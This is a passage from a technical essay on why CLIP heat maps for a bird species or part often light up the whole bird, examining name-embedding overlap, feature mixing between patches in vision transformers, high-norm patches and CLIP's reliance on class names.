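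The ghost and the residual now multiply instead of adding. The softmax then divides by the total over all the words in the prompt, so another word can dim B's map even if the angle between A and B stays the same.

Bilgiç and colleagues' appendix argues that any smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. Their remedy removes from the query what it shares with other names. They expect this to change the text embedding only slightly, because it rotates the embedding instead of shifting it far away. But if names A and B have a cosine of 0.64, they are 50 degrees apart, and removing A from B turns B by 40 degrees. On a sphere of radius 1, that moves B by 0.68, which is not a small change. The linear approximation also generally has a constant term, and the lemma needs a function without one.

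They add that the remedy also raises the scores of the non-linear methods. That is a good reason to try it, but the improvement could have little to do with the linear account.

### A weak ghost on a bright screen

Rescaling makes what a person sees depend much less on the angle. If the residual adds nothing, B's map has the same shape as A's, so the two look identical after rescaling whether the cosine is 0.1 or 0.9. The displayed map depends on how strong the ghost is compared with the residual.

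Thresholding can have the same effect. To turn a heat map into an outline, Tang and colleagues keep every pixel above a fixed fraction of the map's maximum, so a faint map and a strong one with the same shape give the same outline. They warn about the scale in a figure caption because the figure includes a map for a comma, whose actual values are weak.

### How well the angle predicts the heat

Bilgiç and colleagues computed the cosine for all 499,500 pairs of names among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the results confirm the first premise, that names are not at right angles. The lowest cosine was 0.097, the mean 0.593 and the median 0.608. The highest was 1.000, presumably because two classes share a name (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine).

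At the mean cosine, the ghost has a weight of 0.59 and the residual has a length of 0.81. The ghost's weight exceeds the residual's length only when the cosine is above 0.71, meaning the names are less than 45 degrees apart.

Even then the residual can dominate, because image embeddings and text embeddings are far apart in CLIP. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) compares small photographs from CIFAR-10 with their correct class labels and finds cosines of around 0.25. If a photograph has a cosine of 0.25 with its correct label, and a second name has a cosine of 0.59 with that label (the ImageNet mean), the ghost contributes about 0.59 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15 to the photograph's cosine with the second name. Geometrically, the residual could add or subtract as much as 0.78. Actual residuals are probably much smaller, but the angle between the two names doesn't guarantee this.

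Bilgiç and colleagues also tested the connection directly by correlating the cosine between two names with the total heat in the map for the absent one. The table includes AttentionCAM, which is much like Chefer's method but uses only the last layer. The right-hand column shows the square of the correlation, the share of the variation in heat that a straight-line relationship with the cosine accounts for.

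| Method | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 12% |
| DAAM | 0.29 | 8% |
| AttentionCAM | 0.23 | 5% |
| LeGrad | 0.22 | 5% |
| Chefer | 0.18 | 3% |

All five correlations are positive and statistically significant, with p-values (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship) from about 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻³⁰. These values correspond to a sample of roughly 1,000 pairs, which is large enough to make even a correlation of 0.1 significant. Bilgiç and colleagues conclude that overlap between embeddings is a primary cause of the problem, but it accounts for only 3% to 12% of the variation, which makes it hard to call primary on this evidence alone.

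The test may well understate the effect. The lemma predicts the strength of the absent map relative to the present one, but the test measures only the absent map's heat, which is noisy because some photographs give strong maps for any query. If the absent names were also chosen at random, as in the paper's main ImageNet test, very few would be siblings, and most of the cosines would lie in the middle of the range, where a relationship is hard to see.

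There is also a bias in the other direction, because similar names tend to belong to things that look alike. If a photograph of a blue bird gives more heat for "Grandala" than for "teapot", the reason could be the name's overlap with "Blue Grosbeak" or the bird's resemblance to a grandala. The correlation would be positive either way.

### What all names share

A mean cosine of 0.59 is high for 1,000 names that include teapots, sharks and trucks. It means that the average of all the name embeddings has a length of about 0.77, and that about 59% of the squared length of a typical name embedding comes from a component shared across the whole list. A cosine of 0.6 between two bird species would therefore not be evidence that bird names are unusually similar.

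Other measurements of CLIP show the same pattern. In *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), cosine similarities between prompts range from 0.70 to 0.90, while those between prompts and images are much lower. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* reports that class labels cluster together even when they name unrelated things, both in CLIP and in BLIP, another vision-language model.

CLIP's training does little to prevent this. The loss for an image depends only on the differences between its scores for the captions, so a component shared by every caption adds the same amount to each score and cancels out.

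It does not cancel out in a heat map. Split the embedding of a species into three parts:

$$y_c = m + k + d_c$$

Here $m$ is the average of all names, $k$ is what bird names share beyond that, and $d_c$ is the part specific to the species. A linear method then gives

$$F(y_c) = F(m) + F(k) + F(d_c)$$

On a given photograph, $F(m)$ is the same for "Grandala" and "teapot", and $F(k)$ is the same for all birds. The cosine in the lemma combines $m$ and $k$, although they need different explanations.

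Li, Wang and colleagues came close to isolating $F(m)$ in their 2023 study of CLIP's similarity maps, when they drew the map for an empty text consisting only of start and end markers. Since the text names nothing, any heat in its map must come from something other than a concept. They compared this map with maps for labels that did apply to photographs in the PASCAL Context collection, and found the two kinds very similar. Their explanation is that CLIP has learned features for a huge number of categories, that only a few of these features matter for any one label, and that the rest produce the same noise every time.

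This is good evidence that part of every map has nothing to do with the query, but it doesn't explain a heat map that covers the whole bird. The empty text produced spots of heat at irrelevant positions, and CLIP's similarity maps generally favour the background. On photographs of 50 ImageNet classes, Li and colleagues found that the average value was 19 percentage points lower on the object than in the rest of the picture. A faint copy of such a map would therefore light up the background more than the bird.

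The shared component may have a different effect in methods that use gradients or attention, which the comparison with the empty text did not cover. Bilgiç and colleagues query a photograph of a giraffe and a zebra with "bird", which they consider a distant concept, and the standard methods still produce heat. That heat could come from $m$ or from something that all animal names have in common. Maps for "teapot" and for an empty text on the same photograph would help distinguish these two explanations.

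Li and colleagues also noticed that classes with high scores cause false heat in the maps of other classes. This is close to what the lemma describes. They give such classes extra weight when they estimate the shared features, which they then subtract.

### What bird names share

Nobody seems to have published cosines between the names of bird species, so the sizes of $k$ and $d_c$ for birds are guesses. The nearest evidence concerns cats. *LiteEmbed* (2026) applies principal component analysis to CLIP's text embeddings for animals, vehicles and food. This technique finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Along the first direction, the cat breeds Maine Coon and Bengal are close together, while British Shorthair, another cat breed, is far from SUV. The differences between breeds appear along the fourth direction,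 where broad kinds are closer together than they are along the first.

If bird names follow the same pattern, $k$ is large and $d_c$ is small. The maps for two species would then be nearly identical in any photograph, and the lemma would explain more about siblings than the correlations for ImageNet names suggest. But the analysis gives distances only for a few chosen pairs along two directions, which isn't enough to determine how large the overlap is.

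The species with the closest names also may not be the ones that look most alike. *CRCE* (2025), a paper on erasing concepts from image generators, cites evidence that CLIP's cosine similarities sometimes differ from human judgements of similarity.

*The Lie of the Average* (2025) tests something similar on two medical image collections. For each pair of classes, it compares how similar their names are in CLIP with how similar their typical images are. The rank correlation was 0.59 for retinal photographs and 0.28 for skin lesions, and neither was statistically significant. Medical labels are short and technical, so they may be an unusually hard case, but many bird names aren't very descriptive either.

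"Blue Grosbeak" shares a word with "Rose-breasted Grosbeak", a species whose males are black and white with a red breast. It shares no word with "Grandala", a bird that looks much more like the Blue Grosbeak. Comparing the heat maps for these two absent species on a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak would therefore help separate the effect of similar names from that of similar appearance. If "Rose-breasted Grosbeak" is closer than "Grandala" to "Blue Grosbeak" in CLIP's text space, name overlap predicts more heat for "Rose-breasted Grosbeak", while visual resemblance predicts more for "Grandala".

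The lemma also applies to the class weights behind Zhang and colleagues' nearly identical maps for Blue Grosbeak and Grandala, which involved no names. Those weights probably overlap because the birds look alike. So a model can produce the whole-bird heat map without using language.

### A giraffe and a zebra

Image generators have a similar problem with siblings. Tang and colleagues studied it in 2022 by giving Stable Diffusion 2 prompts that name two things. They took the nouns from the 80 object categories of MS COCO and identified siblings using WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. About half of the 1,000 prompts paired siblings, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and the rest paired nouns that aren't siblings, such as "a cake and a bus". Annotators then recorded which objects they saw in each image.

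Both objects appeared in 52% of the images for sibling pairs and 61% of the images for other pairs. The heat maps of the two words had an intersection over union of 46.7% for sibling pairs and 22.9% for other pairs. Accuracy tended to be lower when the maps overlapped more. It was 72% to 78% for pairs with little overlap and 10% to 36% for pairs with a lot.

When the prompt asks for a zebra and a giraffe but the image contains only a giraffe, heat for "zebra" on the giraffe is much like heat for "Grandala" on a Grosbeak. It is hard to tell whether the overlap causes the generator to merge the animals, or whether the heat for both words falls on the giraffe because it is the only animal in the image. The second explanation can't fully account for the overlap, since Tang and colleagues found that siblings had more overlap even among images that showed both objects. They did not measure the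 angles between the words, so their result is consistent with the lemma but does not test it.

The words in a prompt can also affect each other in an image generator's text encoder, before anything is drawn. *Follow the Flow* (2025) uses the term semantic leakage for cases where one word distorts the meaning of another in this way. Its test uses 110 prompts, each with an ambiguous word and a cue that can push it towards the wrong meaning. A prompt counts as a case of leakage if replacing the cue with something neutral restores the intended meaning. This happened for 94% of the prompts with FLUX-schnell, 79% with FLUX-dev and 26% with Nano-Banana, a closed model. This kind of leakage can't explain why a CLIP query for "Grandala" lights up the Blue Grosbeak, because the text encoder processes "Grandala" without "Blue Grosbeak" in the same input.

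The term "leakage" has other meanings too. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) uses it for the effect of irrelevant associations from the prompt on a language model's output. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may say he drives a school bus. In work on concept bottleneck models, leakage usually means that the score for a concept such as "thick beak" carries extra information about the class, which the classifier then uses.

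### Tigers in place of jaguars

Similar animals also make it harder to tell which training images taught a generator a concept. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) is a method for finding these images. It compares the direction in which a training image would push the model with the direction that would make the concept more prominent in the output. It does not score regions of an image or directly use the angle between two names.

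One test used cats, tigers, jaguars, leopards and cheetahs, with eight generated images of each and a pool of 100,000 training images. For each generated image, a vision-language model checked whether the right animal appeared in the ten training images that the new method ranked highest. On average, it appeared in 48% of them. The average was 93% for cats and 66% for tigers, but 30% for leopards and 19% for jaguars. Older methods, which attribute the generated image as a whole, scored close to zero. Using 256 generated images per animal instead of single images raised the new method's overall average to 70% and its average for jaguars to 40%.

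Some of the images the method retrieved for jaguars showed tigers. Park and colleagues suggest that the generator learned what a jaguar looks like partly from more common animals. If so, the method was right to retrieve tigers, because the concept came partly from them. Other explanations are possible. The pool may contain fewer than ten jaguars, as Park and colleagues acknowledge for such concepts in general, and the model that checks the images may confuse jaguars with leopards.

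Mixing can also happen entirely on the image side. *Storybooth* (2025), which is about drawing the same characters consistently across a series of pictures, shows a black-and-white cat generated with a dog's facial features. It attributes the error to self-attention between the dog's patches and the cat's.

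## Why the image features of one part describe the whole bird

Even if two names had nothing in common, their heat maps could still cover the whole bird, because the image encoder mixes information between patches before the model compares them with the text.

Take the photograph of invented bird A again. Its body patch has the feature (1, 0, 0) and its wing patch (0.5, 1, 0), where the second coordinate stands for the mark on the wing. The query (0, 1, 0) asks for that mark and nothing else, and it correctly scores 0 on the body and 1 on the wing. Now mix each patch half and half with the average of the two, which is (0.75, 0.5, 0). The body becomes (0.875, 0.25, 0) and the wing (0.625, 0.75, 0), so the same query scores 0.25 on the body and 0.75 on the wing. Further rounds of mixing bring the two scores closer together:

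| Rounds of mixing | Body | Wing | Body as a share of wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 78% |

If the background stays at 0, an outline drawn at half the maximum covers only the wing after one round and the whole bird after two, even though the query is perfectly clean throughout.

The patch features of one part carry information about the rest of the object, an effect called intra-object leakage. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2026) compares this to metonymy, the figure of speech in which one thing stands for something connected with it, as "the crown" does for a monarchy.

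### Other things called leakage

Semantic leakage comes from the text embeddings, so it would remain even if every patch feature described only its own pixels. The image encoder causes intra-object leakage, which would blur the heat map even for a name whose text embedding is orthogonal to all the others.

Reliance on the background is also different from the mixing of features between parts. When CLIP uses the stream to recognise a water ouzel, removing the background from the photograph would remove that evidence. The head and wings would remain, and their features could still mix.

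Label leakage in a concept bottleneck model means that the score for a concept such as "thick beak" also contains information about the species. This could happen even if the beak's features described only the beak, for instance if the score varied slightly with the beak's exact shade. Aniraj and colleagues study an earlier step, where the beak's features already contain information about the wings before the model computes any concept score.

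### How the wing gets into the beak patch

The vector for a beak patch starts with only that patch's pixels and position, and self-attention then adds information from the other patches. Softmax makes every attention weight greater than zero, so the first layer adds at least a little information from every other patch.

A small feed-forward network then processes each patch separately. It can combine the patch's own information with what it received from other patches, turning "grey curved edge" and "blue feathers nearby" into something like "beak of a blue bird". In the next layer, each patch receives vectors that are already mixed, and this repeats through the network. The attention weights differ from patch to patch, so the half-and-half averaging above is a rough simplification.

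CLIP's loss isn't applied to the individual patch features, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep the parts separate. The class token can use information about the wing just as well if it is stored at the beak. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) notes that results for whole images can keep improving during training while the patch features become noisier.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, studied this exchange in DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without text. They measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches before and after each operation, averaging over 1,000 images and all layers. Self-attention raised the similarity substantially, while the normalisation step just before it lowered the similarity to nearly zero. The rise is consistent with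 patches taking up information about the whole image, but it would also occur if only the class token changed and became more similar to the patches.

### Predicting the wing from the head

Aniraj and colleagues tested for leakage more directly by measuring how well the features of the wrong part predict an attribute. They used CUB, a collection of bird images with 312 attributes, and CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs.

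An algorithm called PDiscoFormer first divided each bird or face into regions. The researchers matched these regions to named parts, using labelled points for the birds and visual inspection for the faces. They averaged the patch features in each region and trained a linear classifier on the result to predict the attributes of every part. For example, a classifier given only the head's features also had to predict the colour of the wings.

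Their measure, part specificity, is the advantage of the right part over the wrong ones. For a part $g$, let $K_g^+$ be the regions that match it and $K_g^-$ the other regions. Then

$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in K_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in K_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

Here $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$ is the mean average precision of region $k$'s classifier on the attributes of part $g$. It is 1 if, for every attribute, the classifier ranks the images that have it above those that lack it. The final score averages $\mathrm{PS}_g$ over all parts. If head features predicted beak attributes with a mean average precision of 0.40 and the other regions averaged 0.38, the part specificity for the head would be 0.02.

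A low value could just mean that the attributes go together. Blue wings often come with a blue head, so a person who saw only the head could guess the colour of the wings. In the ordinary condition, late masking, the whole image passes through the encoder before it is divided into parts. To separate correlation from leakage, the researchers repeated the test with early masking, which blocks attention between parts in every layer, so that the features of the head depend only on the head's pixels. The birds are the same in both conditions, so any correlation between head colour and wing colour remains.

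| Image encoder | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
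| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

With CLIP's ordinary features, the right part of a bird scores only 0.025 higher than the wrong parts. For scale, a related DINOv3 model that could use all the regions reached a precision of about 0.35 on the bird attributes. DINOv3 is the newest encoder in the table and has one of the lowest values for birds. The last four encoders, whose design or training should keep features more local, do little better overall.

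Early masking raises part specificity for every encoder that allows the comparison, which excludes SelfPatch and SAM because they lack the class token the procedure needs. On faces, the increase is between fourfold and fifteenfold. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase on birds as about threefold, but only DINOv3 reaches that, and the average roughly doubles. For MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, specificity on birds rises only from 0.033 to 0.040. They suggest that birds gain less because their attributes are more strongly correlated than face attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling.

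The control therefore shows that correlation between attributes can't be the whole explanation. But it also changes which features are used. Late masking averages the patch features of a part, while early masking reads a separate copy of the class token for each part. If the class token is a better summary, the right part could gain more from it than the wrong ones. This could hardly explain the differences on faces, but it might explain some of the smaller differences on birds.

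### Finding the right part of an X-ray

Part specificity needs attributes that always belong to the same part. A fluid build-up or a lesion can appear in different places in the chest, so Aniraj and colleagues used a second measure for medical images, called most predictive part overlap. For each finding $a$ and each image $s$ that shows it, they take the region $k_a^*$ whose classifier gives the highest score. They then check whether this region's mask $M_{k_a^*}$ touches the mask $M_{g(a)}$ that radiologists drew:

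$$\mathrm{MPPO}_a = \frac{\left|\{s\in S_a : M_{k_a^*}(s)\cap M_{g(a)}(s)\neq\emptyset\}\right|}{|S_a|}$$

$S_a$ is the set of images with the finding. The classifiers used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and the outlines came from a smaller set that radiologists had marked by hand.

Early masking raised the average overlap across ten findings from 0.49 to 0.57 for DINOv3, from 0.52 to about 0.56 for DINOv2, and from 0.53 to 0.62 for RAD-DINO, an encoder specialised for chest X-rays. These gains are less convincing than the results on faces. More than half of RAD-DINO's gain comes from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), where the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.90. All the pneumothorax values are multiples of 0.1, which suggests a test on about ten images. The measure is also easy to satisfy, because touching the radiologist's outline at a single point counts as a success.

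### Readable is not the same as bright

These experiments show what a trained classifier can extract from a patch feature. A heat map instead depends on how strongly the feature points in the direction of the query, so the two can give very different results.

Suppose the invented bird has nine body patches and one wing patch, and each is again mixed half and half with the average of all ten. The wing-mark query now scores 0.05 on each body patch and 0.55 on the wing. The heat map is nearly perfect, since the body is only 9% as bright as the wing. But if the mark is the only thing that affects this coordinate, a linear classifier can multiply the 0.05 by 20 and detect the mark from any body patch, so part specificity would be zero.

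So CLIP's low part specificity doesn't prove that intra-object leakage produces its whole-bird maps. For a small part like the beak to light up the rest of the bird, there would have to be something stronger than even mixing, such as attention that singles out the beak and copies its features widely. To settle this, someone would have to draw heat maps for the same part queries with and without early masking.

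When leakage brightens the wrong patch, the heat map can correctly show where the information is in the final layer but mislead readers about which pixels it came from. For example, a body patch can be bright for "wing mark" because it holds information from pixels on the wing. Maps based on the final patch features can't distinguish these two locations. The Chefer method is meant to do so by following attention back through the layers.

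### Why CLIP's maps favour the background

Information about the bird also reaches the image features of the background. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity maps were biased toward the background in all five versions of CLIP they tested. Across four datasets, the average value on the object minus the average off it ranged from −9.9 to −27.9, on a scale from −100 to 100.

They traced the inversion to self-attention. In the last layer, they took the patch with the highest match score and checked which patches it attended to. For most images, little of its attention went to the object. Training doesn't require $Q$ and $K$, which set the attention weights, to pair a patch with others that show the same thing, so a patch of sky can take in information from patches of the bird, and vice versa.

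Li and colleagues then replaced the comparison $QK^\top$ with $VV^\top$, so that each patch attends mostly to itself and to patches with similar content. Making this change in only the last layer, without retraining, raised the difference on PASCAL Context from −16.73 to 29.13. When they changed several layers, the difference was −7.73, because the later layers received inputs unlike those they had been trained on.

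Much of the damage therefore happens in the last layer, possibly because of how CLIP computes its match score. The score uses only the class token's output from that layer. The loss never depends on the patches' outputs there, so training doesn't directly shape their final round of mixing. This can't fully explain why a beak's features describe the whole bird, however. Patches of the same bird resemble each other, so attention between similar patches may make the bird stand out from the sky while still mixing its parts.

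### Patches that store the whole image

A few background patches even lose most of their own content. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patches in the largest DINOv2 model had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm patches appeared mostly in uniform areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours and adds little information. They emerged around the middle layers, and only after a third of training.

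The researchers trained linear classifiers on single patches to find out what they contained. A classifier could tell where in the image an ordinary patch came from 41.7% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time for a high-norm patch. High-norm patches were also worse for reconstructing the original pixels. For naming the species in CUB the order was reversed:

| Source of the features | Accuracy on bird species |
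|---|---|
| One ordinary patch | 18.6% |
| One high-norm patch | 84.9% |
| Class token | 91.3% |

A classifier can therefore identify the bird from the features of a patch of empty sky almost as well as from the class token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

Accuracy for ordinary patches is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species, but it should be much higher if every patch held a full description of the bird. Many of the randomly chosen patches will have been background, so accuracy may be higher for patches on the bird itself.

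*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on more models, including OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. In the base-sized OpenCLIP model, classifying ImageNet photographs from one high-norm patch was 69.5% accurate, compared with 59.2% from an ordinary patch and 75.8% from the class token. High-norm patches were again worse for reconstructing pixels. Predictions of a patch's position were exactly right slightly more often for high-norm patches than for ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), but were further off on average. The replication also found high-norm patches in smaller models, although they had been thought to occur only in large ones, and found bright spots in attention maps that did not correspond to high-norm patches.

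High-norm patches don't explain CLIP's inverted maps well. Darcet and colleagues had removed these patches by training models with registers, a few extra vectors that can store the global information instead. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the object. This happened in 39.8% of images for OpenCLIP without registers and 37.6% for OpenCLIP with them. The original DINO has no high-norm patches, yet it scored only 45.3%, compared with 71.1% for a convolutional network trained the same way.

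Shi and colleagues attribute this to what they call lazy aggregation. Most patches in a typical photograph are background, and a model trained only on labels or captions for whole images can lower its loss by spreading information about the object into them. In one test, they removed patches from the input of a transformer trained on ImageNet. Removing the half most similar to the class token did not hurt accuracy, and some removals raised it slightly, but removing the least similar patches cut it sharply. Accuracy did not depend on the pixels in the most similar patches, so the information that made their features resemble the class token probably came from elsewhere in the image.

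They also trained small transformers in which patches could exchange information only within small windows. With windows in every layer, the best-matching patch lay in the object's box 59.8% of the time instead of 50.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. This is good evidence that long-range attention contributes to the problem, but it can't be the only cause, since the best-matching patch still lay outside the box in 40% of the images. The low scores were also present from the start of training, long before high-norm patches appear in DINOv2. This fits the view of Shi and colleagues that these patches are a late symptom.

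Researchers still disagree about what the unusual patches contain. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) cites conflicting results on whether they hold global information or none, and finds that some have short vectors. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, argue that they mainly carry texture and background structure. When they switched off the five most active features in such patches, the model's later representation changed by only 0.31%. But they studied one layer of the small DINOv2 model, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers. They selected the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors, which in that model may be ordinary patches. Their result is therefore weak evidence about OpenCLIP or the largest DINOv2.

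Removing the bright spots also doesn't guarantee a more informative map. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the class token may get most of its information from the registers. If so, an attention map over the patches would leave out most of what the model used, even if it looks clean.

### Cutting a part off from its surroundings

Mixing also helps the encoder recognize parts. A patch that shows part of a hoof may be just a brown shape until the encoder takes the rest of the horse into account. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) measured how much recognizing a part depends on this context. They used LLaVA and similar models, which pass CLIP's patch features to a language model that can write about the image.

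Their test covered 2,840 labelled parts of people and six kinds of animal in 567 photographs. At each layer of the language model, they converted the vector of every patch on a part into a ranking of all the words in the vocabulary. The score for the part depends on the rank $r$ of its name and the vocabulary size $|V|$:

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log |V|}$$

Each part gets the score of its best patch. In the largest model, LLaVA 13B, bird parts averaged 0.90, which corresponds to roughly third place in a vocabulary of about 32,000. The word "bird" scored 0.85 on the same patches, so the patches identified the whole bird almost as well as the part.

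The researchers then blocked attention between the patches of a part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference to the score, so CLIP's features already contained most of what was needed. Blocking it in both the image encoder and the language model caused a large drop. Blocking it only in the image encoder caused a much smaller drop, because the language model supplied much of the missing context.

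How much the language model could compensate depended on which encoder layers had their attention blocked. For LLaVA 13B, blocking attention in the last six of CLIP's 24 layers did almost no harm, but blocking it in the last 18 made parts about as hard to identify as blocking it in all 24. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers do something the language model can't replace, but their results point to layers 7 to 18, since keeping attention in only the first six didn't help.

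The test can't show whether a part's name spreads to the wrong patches, because it checks the rank of "beak" only on patches that contain the beak. A model that also ranked "beak" first on the tail would get the same score. In a smaller experiment, the researchers labelled every patch with its highest-ranked part and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines. LLaVA 13B reached an average IoU of only 14.8%, compared with 22.3% for CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects. LLaVA is clearly much better at naming parts than at separating them, although some of its errors come from the coarse patches.

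When a heat map comes from CLIP alone, there is no language model to compensate for weak features. Takishita and colleagues also ran the naming test with CLIP's own text encoder, restricting the class token to the part's patches in the last two layers. CLIP did far worse than LLaVA, although both use the same kind of image encoder. They attribute the gap to CLIP's text encoder, which seems to match names of whole objects to the image much better than names of parts.

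## Whether the model can tell the concepts apart at all

Overlapping names and mixed image features can both spoil a heat map even if the model can tell two species apart, but the model may not be able to. A whole-bird map for "Blue Grosbeak" could come from a model that has never learned how a Blue Grosbeak differs from a Grandala. It could also come from a model that separates them by faint cues all over the bird or by the trees behind it. Or the model might rely on the wings while the heat map fails to show it.

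A better attribution method helps only if the model uses the wings and the map fails to show it. If the cues are spread across the bird, the whole-bird map is faithful. If the model never learned the difference, the model or the query has to change.

### Hiding one part at a time

The heat map can't show which situation applies, but hiding parts of the bird can. The quantity to watch is the lead, meaning the match score of the right species minus that of its sibling. Here are invented leads of "Blue Grosbeak" over "Grandala" for three models:

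| What the model sees | Distinction missing | Cues spread out | Cue in the wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Body hidden | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wings hidden | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Beak hidden | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Background hidden | 0 | 4 | 5 |

All three models could produce the same map for "Blue Grosbeak", because the blue body can raise the score for that species without contributing much to the lead. Removing the wing's pixels is still a valid test when information mixes between patches, because it removes the information those pixels held, wherever the encoder would have stored it.

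A test that hides parts of the bird can still mislead when cues are redundant. If the wings and the tail are each enough to identify the species, hiding either one changes little, so the cue looks spread out or unused. Showing the model only the wings would reveal that they are enough.

A lead of zero needs a second test because it has two possible causes. Either the image features don't capture the difference between the species, or they do and the two names don't match it. A linear classifier trained to identify the species from the image features can distinguish these cases. If it succeeds, the features contain the difference and the problem is with the names.

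For a part query such as "beak", the equivalent question is whether the score falls when the beak is out of sight.

### The score for a beak that isn't visible

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested CLIP on this question by comparing different photographs instead of hiding parts of the same one. They chose a class, a concept strongly linked to it (such as a body part), and another class without that concept. They drew random photographs of the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it visible, and the other class. For each group, they averaged the CLIP scores for the concept's name, and they repeated the draw ten times.

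The failure rate is the share of cases in which photographs without the concept scored higher than photographs with it. MonumAI, the third collection, contains photographs of monuments with parts such as arches and domes.

| Collection | Concept visible | Same class, not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |
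| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |

On CUB, the score for a part is the same whether or not the part is visible, and the failure rate is 0.50, the same as chance. Changing the class lowers the score by almost 3 points. The score for "beak" therefore seems to measure how much the photograph looks like the class that has the beak. Scores on ImageNet and MonumAI are only slightly more sensitive to the part itself.

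If that is right, a whole-bird map for "beak" is faithful, because there is little local evidence for it to miss.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A bird whose beak is out of view may be facing away and showing more of its back, which could raise the score and offset the loss of the beak. Scores within each CUB group also have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a small effect could go undetected. Blurring the beak in the same photograph would avoid both problems. Still, any effect of the beak would have to be small compared with the effect of the class.

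### Names outweigh descriptions

The same imbalance appears when the wording of the query changes. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared queries that name a class with queries that only describe it, such as "fluffy tails". Averaged over three datasets and three versions of CLIP, accuracy was 78.24% with names and 24.31% with descriptions. On pet photographs, accuracy fell from 88% to 15%.

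Some of this drop is unavoidable, because many breeds have fluffy tails and no model could pick the right one from that alone. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the right name and adding a description that doesn't fit, as in "a bird with blue wheels". This lowered the similarity by an average of 0.23 points over six datasets, compared with 5.91 for a wrong name. On flowers, queries with the wrong descriptions scored slightly higher than those with the right ones.

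On the pet photographs, wrong names caused a drop of 10.18 points, the largest of any dataset. CLIP clearly separates many pet breeds by name. But the drop is an average over all the wrong names, so it is weak evidence of whether CLIP can tell the two most similar breeds apart.

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) reports much the same result for birds. Each query contained a species name and a list of attributes, such as "black crown". Replacing the name with another species' name lowered accuracy by 73 to 91 percentage points, while replacing the attributes lowered it by about 1 to 11. These ranges cover one large CLIP-style model before fine-tuning and after four kinds of fine-tuning on CUB, with one training run per kind.

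The models do use some information from the attributes, but the name outweighs it when both are present. In another test, Onda and colleagues removed the name and offered two descriptions of the same bird that differed in one attribute. Six pretrained models chose the correct description a median of 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Fine-tuning on names and attributes combined in one ordinary sentence left this figure at 69.9%. It reached 74.7% when the researchers encoded names and attributes separately during training and left out the name's separate contribution half the time. These results don't show that a model uses the crown itself when it scores "black crown" higher, since other parts of the bird may indicate the crown's colour. Onda and colleagues warn against treating the test as a measure of localization.

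A user who types "bird with a red beak" should therefore expect a map much like the one for "bird". The scores don't strictly prove this, because extra heat on the beak could cancel out heat lost elsewhere and leave the total unchanged.

### How well models name bird species

Models identify species more accurately from names than from descriptions, but how much more accurately depends on the model. In zero-shot classification, the model compares a photograph with every candidate name and picks the best match, without training on labelled examples. Onda and colleagues measured 57.18% accuracy on CUB's 200 species for OpenAI's CLIP with the ViT-L/14 image encoder. DFN5B, a larger CLIP-style model trained on filtered web data, reached 88.80%.

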